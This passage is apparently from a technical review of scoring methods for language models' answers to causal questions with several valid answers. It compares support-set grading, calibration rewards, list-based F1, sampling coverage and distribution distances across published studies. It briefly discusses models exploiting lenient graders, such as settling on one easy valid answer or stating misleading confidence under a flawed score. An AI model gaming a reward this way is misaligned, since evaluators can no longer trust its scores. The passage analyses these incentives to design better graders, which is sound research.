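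Narrowing can reinforce mistakes as well as remove them. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured the spread of final answers over 256 responses per question for two small Qwen models. Training reduced the spread even on questions that the starting models almost never got right, where it often left the model concentrating on a wrong answer.

Some results limit how much we can blame on the reward. Wu and colleagues found several tasks on which ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. The share of questions solved within 256 attempts held steady or rose on all six benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning, but fell on four with reinforcement learning. On one of those four, Minerva, reinforcement learning led 40.8% to 36.0% at one attempt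 but trailed 55.1% to 66.9% at 256.

CauSim's own training is also supervised, and one of its results shows no narrowing. For programs based on a clinical scale for strokes, Astorga and colleagues compared a model trained on 50 questions of each type with one trained on 1,000. With nine variables, the first model solved 43% of questions in at least one of several attempts, and the second solved 66%. But the comparison did not include the untrained model.

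Researchers disagree about the cause of the losses. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether less varied output was the cause. It made a trained model sample more randomly, until its output was as varied as the starting model's. The trained model then solved slightly more questions over many attempts, but still fewer than the starting model, so lost variety was only part of the explanation. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the type of penalty developers use. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that both usual directions of the Kullback-Leibler penalty can lead to collapse, and that the rewards and the starting model matter more.

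### Training on causal questions with several answers

Sinha and colleagues ran the experiment closest to support-set training, using HypoSpace, a benchmark of questions with several valid answers. In its causal task, a model sees which of four variables respond when an experimenter disturbs others, and has to propose a causal graph that fits these observations. Every graph that fit earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0.

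They trained Gemma-3 4B on 50 such problems and sampled it repeatedly on 50 others. After training with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with others to the same question, the model's samples covered 16.0% of the valid graphs.

Sinha and colleagues then divided each reward by how often the answer had occurred in its group of samples, so that rare correct answers earned more. Coverage rose to 43.9% with the best of the 15 combinations of settings they tried. The other 14 also beat ordinary GRPO, but their coverage ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the settings. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety ordinary training removed.

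A separate experiment shows where a starting preference can come from. In a grid, 35 routes led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals earned the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up at the goal with 35 routes almost every time. Causal questions have a similar imbalance. Only one of 27 combinations makes a boosted patient severely ill, so a model that tries combinations at random starts out strongly favoring other answers.

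A model can cover all the possible answers and still give them the wrong probabilities. With equal rewards, the corrected method trains the model towards an even split, 50% "mild" and 50% "moderate" for the example patient. Sinha and colleagues prove that in the idealised case their method makes each answer's frequency proportional to its reward, so setting the reward to p(a) instead of 1 would change the target to 23.5% "mild" and 76.5% "moderate".

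### Adding a proper score to the reward

Instead of changing how often a model gives each answer, a trainer can have it state a probability and reward accuracy in that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer together with a confidence c between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

The second term is a Brier loss for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, stating c = p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so stating confidence honestly doesn't conflict with accuracy.

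With the logarithmic score, a model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer than by trying to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, while an answer with an even chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

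The table compares this reward with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
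|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the tasks used for training. On other tasks, it rose by 2.3 points in one case and fell by 1.6 in the other. A version first trained to imitate another model's discussions of uncertainty had even lower calibration errors after maths training, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model.

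Better calibration didn't make the confidence very informative. On HotpotQA, the average Brier loss fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that stated "62%" every time would have had a loss of about 0.24. Responses grew from 92 to 249 tokens on average, mostly because of the added discussion of uncertainty. Without that discussion, the trained model used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09.

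Adding this reward to support-set grading would not teach a model the true probabilities. The grader marks "mild" correct every time because it is a possible answer, so the model would earn the most reward by stating 100% confidence, even though a mild infection has a probability of only 23.5%.

A trainer could fix this by grading each answer against a single run of the causal model, using noise values drawn from those that fit the record. The best response would then be "moderate" with 76.5% confidence, for an expected reward of 0.58, compared with 0.06 for "mild" with 23.5%. Because only two outcomes are possible, the confidence figure gives the whole distribution. For a primed patient with nothing else known, the best response would be "moderate" with 46.6% confidence, which doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other three outcomes. The trainer would have to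 ask for all four probabilities and score them together. This is practical for four outcomes, though Damani and colleagues consider complete distributions generally impractical when the number of possible answers is very large.

### An experiment still to run

None of these studies trained a model on causal questions with several possible answers and then compared how often it gave each answer with that answer's probability under the causal model. Sinha and colleagues measured coverage, and their task assigns no probabilities to the graphs.

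A researcher could run a simple test with the infection model by writing a second version that reverses the original probabilities, giving the attenuated strain 65% and the wildtype strain 20%. Every support set would stay the same, so any given answer would earn the same mark in both versions. But for the patient in the example, the true probability of "mild" would rise from 23.5% to 76.5%. The researcher could then train one copy of a language model on each version and sample both copies many times.

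The derivations predict that the reward will not make the two copies diverge. But they assume that training can change each answer's probability separately, whereas a language model reads the probabilities in the question and reasons before it answers. Practice with many programs might teach the model to imagine cases in proportion to those probabilities. It might equally teach the model to pick whichever noise value is easiest to work with, since that always passes.

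## Which other scoring methods repair the weaknesses?

Support-set grading can't show whether a model knows the other possible answers or knows which answers are likely. Other scoring methods can, but they require more work from the model or the evaluator.

For the boosted patient about whom nothing else is known, the true probabilities are 60.8% mild, 21.3% moderate, 17.4% no infection and 0.6% severe. Support-set grading gives full marks to a model that always answers "severe", a model that always answers "mild", and a model that draws its answers from the true probabilities.

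### Asking for every possible answer

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to list all the possible answers. Each question shows a short Python function that takes a visible input x and one or more hidden inputs, and gives the result for one value of x. The model has to work out what the function could have returned for a different x if the hidden inputs stayed the same.

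In an invented example, a function multiplies x by a hidden whole number r between 1 and 6 and returns the remainder after dividing by 6. It returned 4 when x was 2, so r must be 2 or 5. If x had been 5, the function would have returned 4 (if r is 2) or 1 (if r is 5), so the complete answer is 1 and 4. Vashishtha and colleagues also ended their training functions with a remainder step, so that several hidden values would fit one result.

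They scored the lists in two ways. Exact match gives a mark only if the list L is the same as the support set A. F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × (number of answers in both L and A) / (number in L + number in A)

| List given | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

F1 and exact-match scores can differ widely. On short functions with if-else conditions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 50.6% but an exact-match score of 25.6%.

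Vashishtha and colleagues wrote a second version of each question that reveals the hidden inputs, which makes abduction unnecessary. They report that the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25 to 40% lower when the inputs were hidden, and they attribute the drop to abduction. But hiding an input can turn a question with one answer into a question with several, so part of the drop may come from incomplete lists of answers.

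Their word problems allow a cleaner comparison. In one, six catering trays cost $353.88 including an unknown fee per tray, and the model has to calculate the price of eleven. Only one fee fits, so the problem has one answer. On problems of this type, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when the text stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it didn't. Across the eight models tested, the drop ranged from about 7 to 25 percentage points. GPT-5.5 showed almost no such gap in *CauSim*, where some questions can be answered by copying.

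In their written reasoning, some models assumed an arbitrary value for the hidden input because the problem looked too complex. Support-set grading would reward this whenever the assumed value led to a possible answer. Asking for the whole list and grading it by exact match would catch it on any question with more than one possible answer.

Exact match also works as a training reward. Only one list earns the reward, so a model can't do well by settling on one answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's exact-match score from 28.2% to 58.3% on long if-else functions, which were not in its training data. Training the same model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised the score to 41.7%. On functions with while loops, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 3.3% to 8.1%, and imitation lowered it to 2.1%.

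Even a complete list of possible outcomes doesn't show how likely each one is. All four outcomes are possible for both boosted and primed patients, so a model that lists all four every time gets full marks on both. It would also get an F1 of 0.86 for a naive patient, even though naive patients can't escape infection. Lists also get long if each answer must include exposure and innate immunity.

### Sampling and counting

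An evaluator can instead ask for one answer at a time and count the different answers. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models this way. In its benchmark's three tasks, models propose causal graphs that fit experimental results, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, and logical formulas that relate two parents' traits to an outcome. The causal graphs in the training experiment described earlier came from this benchmark.

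The evaluator knows every valid answer to each problem and normally asks for as many proposals as there are valid answers. Three scores describe the result:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, which is the same as the average support-set mark.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery, or coverage, is the share of all valid answers that the model finds at least once.

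A high uniqueness score means little if the proposals are invalid. On a problem about six yeast genes, 85.7% of Claude Opus 4's proposals were new, but none fitted the data.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found at least 95% of the answers to block problems with 27 solutions. Chen and colleagues then gave them problems with 125 possible stacks or 160 possible graphs. Every answer the models proposed was still valid, but they found only 65% to 79% of the stacks and 58% to 72% of the graphs.

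To judge these figures, it helps to know what chance would produce. If a model gives answer a with probability q(a) and draws n answers independently, its expected coverage of the support set A is

(1 / |A|) × Σ [1 − (1 − q(a))ⁿ], summed over every a in A

A model that spread 160 independent draws evenly over 160 graphs would find about 63% of them. GPT-5 found 71%. But the benchmark includes earlier proposals in the input for each new one, so a model that never repeated itself could find all 160.

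Coverage is much worse if a model gives the same few answers most of the time. Suppose five of the 160 graphs account for 99% of its answers. Then 160 independent draws will contain fewer than seven different graphs on average, although every draw is valid.

More samples don't always solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on the hardest logic problems, recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't reduce the number of answers already found in a run, so the decreases must come from differences between runs or from the way the longer history affected new proposals. Asking separately for formulas at each level of complexity helped four of the seven models and hurt the other three.

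A model with the wrong probabilities can also get higher coverage than one with the right ones. With four draws for the boosted patient, a model that follows the true probabilities covers 53.7% of the outcomes on average, while one that gives each outcome a quarter of the time covers 68.4%. The evaluator would need 532 draws from the accurate model for a 95% chance of seeing "severe" at least once. Counting rare and common outcomes equally is still useful when the aim is to avoid overlooking any, as in the ward that can't treat severe cases.

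### Accepting only typical answers

Researchers who evaluate image generators use a score called precision, which is much like support-set grading. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) defines it as the probability that a generated image falls within the support of the real images. Recall is the probability that a real image falls within the support of the generated images.

Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed a stricter version called α-precision. It replaces the full support with the smallest region that holds a share α of the probability, and treats everything outside as an outlier. Each artificial record scores 1 inside the estimated region and 0 outside, and the average is the α-precision (*TVineSynth*, 2025). The measure is still used for artificial data tables, for example in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026).

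An evaluator with a causal model and a short list of answers can calculate the region exactly, by adding answers from the most likely downward until their total probability reaches α. With α = 95%, the accepted outcomes are:

| Patient | Accepted outcomes | Their total probability | Possible outcomes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted | Mild, moderate, no infection | 99.4% | Severe |
| Primed | Moderate, mild, severe | 97.5% | No infection |
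| Naive | Moderate, severe, mild | 100% | – |

Boosted and primed patients have the same support, but the threshold gives them different sets of correct answers, so "severe" is now wrong for a boosted patient and right for a primed one. The threshold would also exclude the careless clerk's one-in-a-million errors.

But the evaluator has to choose the threshold, and small changes can matter. At 90%, a severe infection would no longer be an accepted answer for a primed patient, even though a hospital may care most about such a rare and dangerous outcome.

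Ties are another difficulty. If answers about the boosted patient must include exposure and innate immunity, the 13 most likely answers together have 93.9% of the probability. The next two have 1.75% each, and adding either would take the total past 95%. The evaluator must accept both or choose one arbitrarily.

With a single threshold, a model that always answers "mild" also scores better than one that follows the true probabilities, because the first passes every time and the second fails 0.6% of the time. Alaa and colleagues avoid this by varying α. If the threshold is low enough to accept only "mild", the accurate model passes 60.8% of the time, which is the probability of that outcome. The model that always answers "mild" still passes every time, which shows that its answers are too concentrated. A companion measure, β-recall, also detects this fault, because only 60.8% of real boosted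 patients have the one outcome that this model gives.

### Credit in proportion to probability

An evaluator can score each answer by its probability under the causal model, P(a), instead of accepting or rejecting it. Dividing by the probability of the most likely answer makes the maximum score 1 on every question. For a boosted patient, "mild" then scores 1, "moderate" 0.35, "no infection" 0.29 and "severe" 0.01.

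This is fairer than accepting only the most likely answer. For a primed patient, "moderate" scores 1 and "mild" scores 0.97 because their probabilities are close.

However, it has the same flaw as matching a single run of the causal model. Without the division, the two methods give the same expected mark, so the best strategy is again to always name the most likely outcome.

Probability credit is therefore a good way to grade a best guess. Unlike matching against a single run, it doesn't penalize a sensible answer for bad luck. But it is a poor test of whether a model knows the whole distribution.

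### Distributions, stated or sampled

An evaluator who wants the whole distribution can ask for a probability for each outcome and apply a Brier or logarithmic score. This repairs both weaknesses because the true distribution is the single best reply. This method requires arithmetic, longer answers, and a rule for replies whose probabilities don't add up to 100%. A model may also state accurate probabilities when asked for them and still answer "severe" when asked for an outcome, so the score applies only to the stated probabilities.

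The alternative is to sample many answers and compare their frequencies with the true probabilities. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the model that always answers "mild", that share is 39.2%.

With 100 samples, even a model that follows the true probabilities exactly will show an average distance of about five percentage points by chance. Quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves this error.

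Two answers per question are enough for a score without this bias, provided the evaluator averages over many questions. If the model gives a and then b in separate sessions, the score is

p(a) + p(b) − 1 if the answers are the same, and p(a) + p(b) otherwise

The score's expected value is 2 Σ p(a)q(a) − Σ q(a)², which equals Σ p(a)² minus the squared distance between the two distributions, so it is highest only when q = p. The formula combines probability credit with a penalty for repetition, which removes the incentive to always name the most likely outcome. For the boosted patient, a model that follows the true probabilities averages 0.445, one that always answers "mild" averages 0.216, and one that always answers "severe" averages −0.989. The sessions must be separate, because a model that could see its first answer could avoid the penalty by choosing a different one.

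Comparisons based on samples also depend on how randomly a language model chooses its words, which developers can set. With the randomness turned off, the model may give the same answer every time, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to other answers. The evaluator should therefore ask the model to imagine one randomly chosen patient and use the same settings for every model compared.

### One patient, several scores

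The next table shows how the three imaginary models score under these methods, assuming that each model gives every outcome it would ever answer when asked for a list, and states how often it gives each outcome when asked for probabilities. The sampled distance in the last row ignores chance variation.

| Scoring method | Always "severe" | Always "mild" | Follows the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
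| Support-set grading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole list, exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole list, F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Coverage in four samples | 25% | 25% | 53.7% |
| Smallest set holding 95% | 0% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Probability credit | 0.6% | 60.8% | 44.5% |
| Brier loss of stated probabilities (lower is better) | 1.989 | 0.784 | 0.555 |
| Distance of sampled answers (lower is better) | 99.4% | 39.2% | 0% |

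Lists and coverage identify the model that can give all four outcomes, but they give "severe" and "mild" the same score as single answers. The 95% set and probability credit separate those two answers, but they give the top rank to the model that always answers "mild". Only the methods in the last two rows rank the accurate model first, the "mild" model second and the "severe" model last.

The scripts in *CauSim* could produce all these scores, although the methods that use likelihood would also need the probability of each noise value.

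### Testing a mechanism on new interventions

All these methods grade answers to a question about a known causal model. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead tests whether language models can work out the causal model. In each of its 1,300 problems, the language model sees a table of results from several interventions on a small system of yes/no variables and has to write a formula for every variable that has causes in the system. The evaluator then runs the formulas on interventions that the language model hasn't seen.

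Suppose A and B are equal in every case shown, and Y always matches them. The formulas "Y = A" and "Y = B" both fit, so a grader who accepts any consistent formula would accept either. An intervention that makes A true and B false shows which one is wrong. This test checks only a formula's results, so the wording doesn't matter.

Only some problems reveal the order in which the variables influence one another. The table gives the share of problems where a system's formulas reproduced every case shown, and the share where they also got every new intervention right. The last row shows results for a conventional program that searches for formulas that fit.

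| System | Order given: cases shown | Order given: new interventions too | Order hidden: cases shown | Order hidden: new interventions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 29.2% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | 36.0% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 26.0% | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Search program | 98.0% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 53.6% |

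The search program shows how much a consistency test can miss. When given the order, it almost always found a set of formulas that fitted, but about four in ten of those sets failed on at least one new intervention.

Partial credit can also make a model look more accurate than it is. When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.891 for identifying which variables directly affect which others, but it got the complete set of links right in only 28% of problems.

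A failure on new interventions doesn't always mean that the model reasoned badly, because the cases shown may not rule out every wrong formula. Batzoglou therefore added cases until they ruled out every alternative model that language models or search programs had found. Even with the added cases, hiding the order made the problems harder.

One version of the task directly tests whether a model recognises that the data allow more than one explanation. The model receives a set of formulas that fits the data and must give a different set that also fits, and an intervention that would distinguish the two sets. Language models did substantially better on this than when they had to find the formulas from scratch.

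Testing on new interventions could catch faulty translations of existing knowledge, such as the program in which smoking is harmless. It would not replace support-set grading in *CauSim*, where the question already contains the causal model. Such tests can miss errors involving hidden noise, because the results of interventions don't determine every counterfactual. *ReplaySCM* avoids this problem by making every variable visible.

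### When the ranking changes

A different score matters most when it changes which model an evaluator would choose. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because their validity score is support-set grading under another name. These are the results on their hardest logic problems:

| Model | Validity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 11.0% |
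| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Grok-4 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.9% | 23.8% |

The two models with the highest validity have the lowest recovery because they kept repeating a few valid formulas. The top three validity scores are too close, and vary too much between problems, for their exact order to mean much. But GPT-4o also had the highest validity at the middle level of difficulty, with 83.0% to GPT-5's 74.9%, while its recovery was 27.3% to GPT-5's 72.3%.

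Rankings can change even between two scores for the same lists. On long if-else functions, Vashishtha and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after imitation training | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after reinforcement learning | 50.3% | 39.6% |

o4-mini comes first on both F1 and exact match. The small model trained with reinforcement learning comes last on F1 but second on exact match, ahead of GPT-4o and a model from its own family almost 50 times its size. Its training rewarded exact matches, which may explain why it more often got a list completely right or badly wrong.

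In *ReplaySCM*, when the order is given, Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on the cases shown but lower on new interventions. When the order is hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from sixth to third among the nine language models tested.

Items with several acceptable answers can also distort the choice of a grader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) examines language models that grade the outputs of other AI systems. Developers usually check such a judge against human ratings, but an ambiguous item can have more than one correct rating. The study found that this ambiguity affects which judge an evaluator selects and what the evaluator concludes about the systems under test. Asking human raters for every rating they consider acceptable would be equivalent to asking a model for its whole list.

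The scoring method can also change how large an improvement looks. Astorga and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on questions about three Bayesian networks before and after causal training. They scored its answers in three ways: whether a single attempt was correct, whether any of several attempts was correct, and whether the majority vote among several attempts was correct.

| Network | One attempt | At least one correct | Majority vote |
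|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA | 4.0% → 15.5% | 22.0% → 23.5% | 11.0% → 16.5% |
| CANCER | 6.5% → 11.5% | 30.0% → 31.5% | 10.0% → 13.0% |
| SURVEY | 1.0% → 5.5% | 13.5% → 14.5% | 2.5% → 5.5% |

After training, accuracy on ASIA almost quadrupled with one attempt but hardly changed with several. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer. Neither figure measures coverage, because a model that finds one possible answer gets the same credit as one that finds them all.
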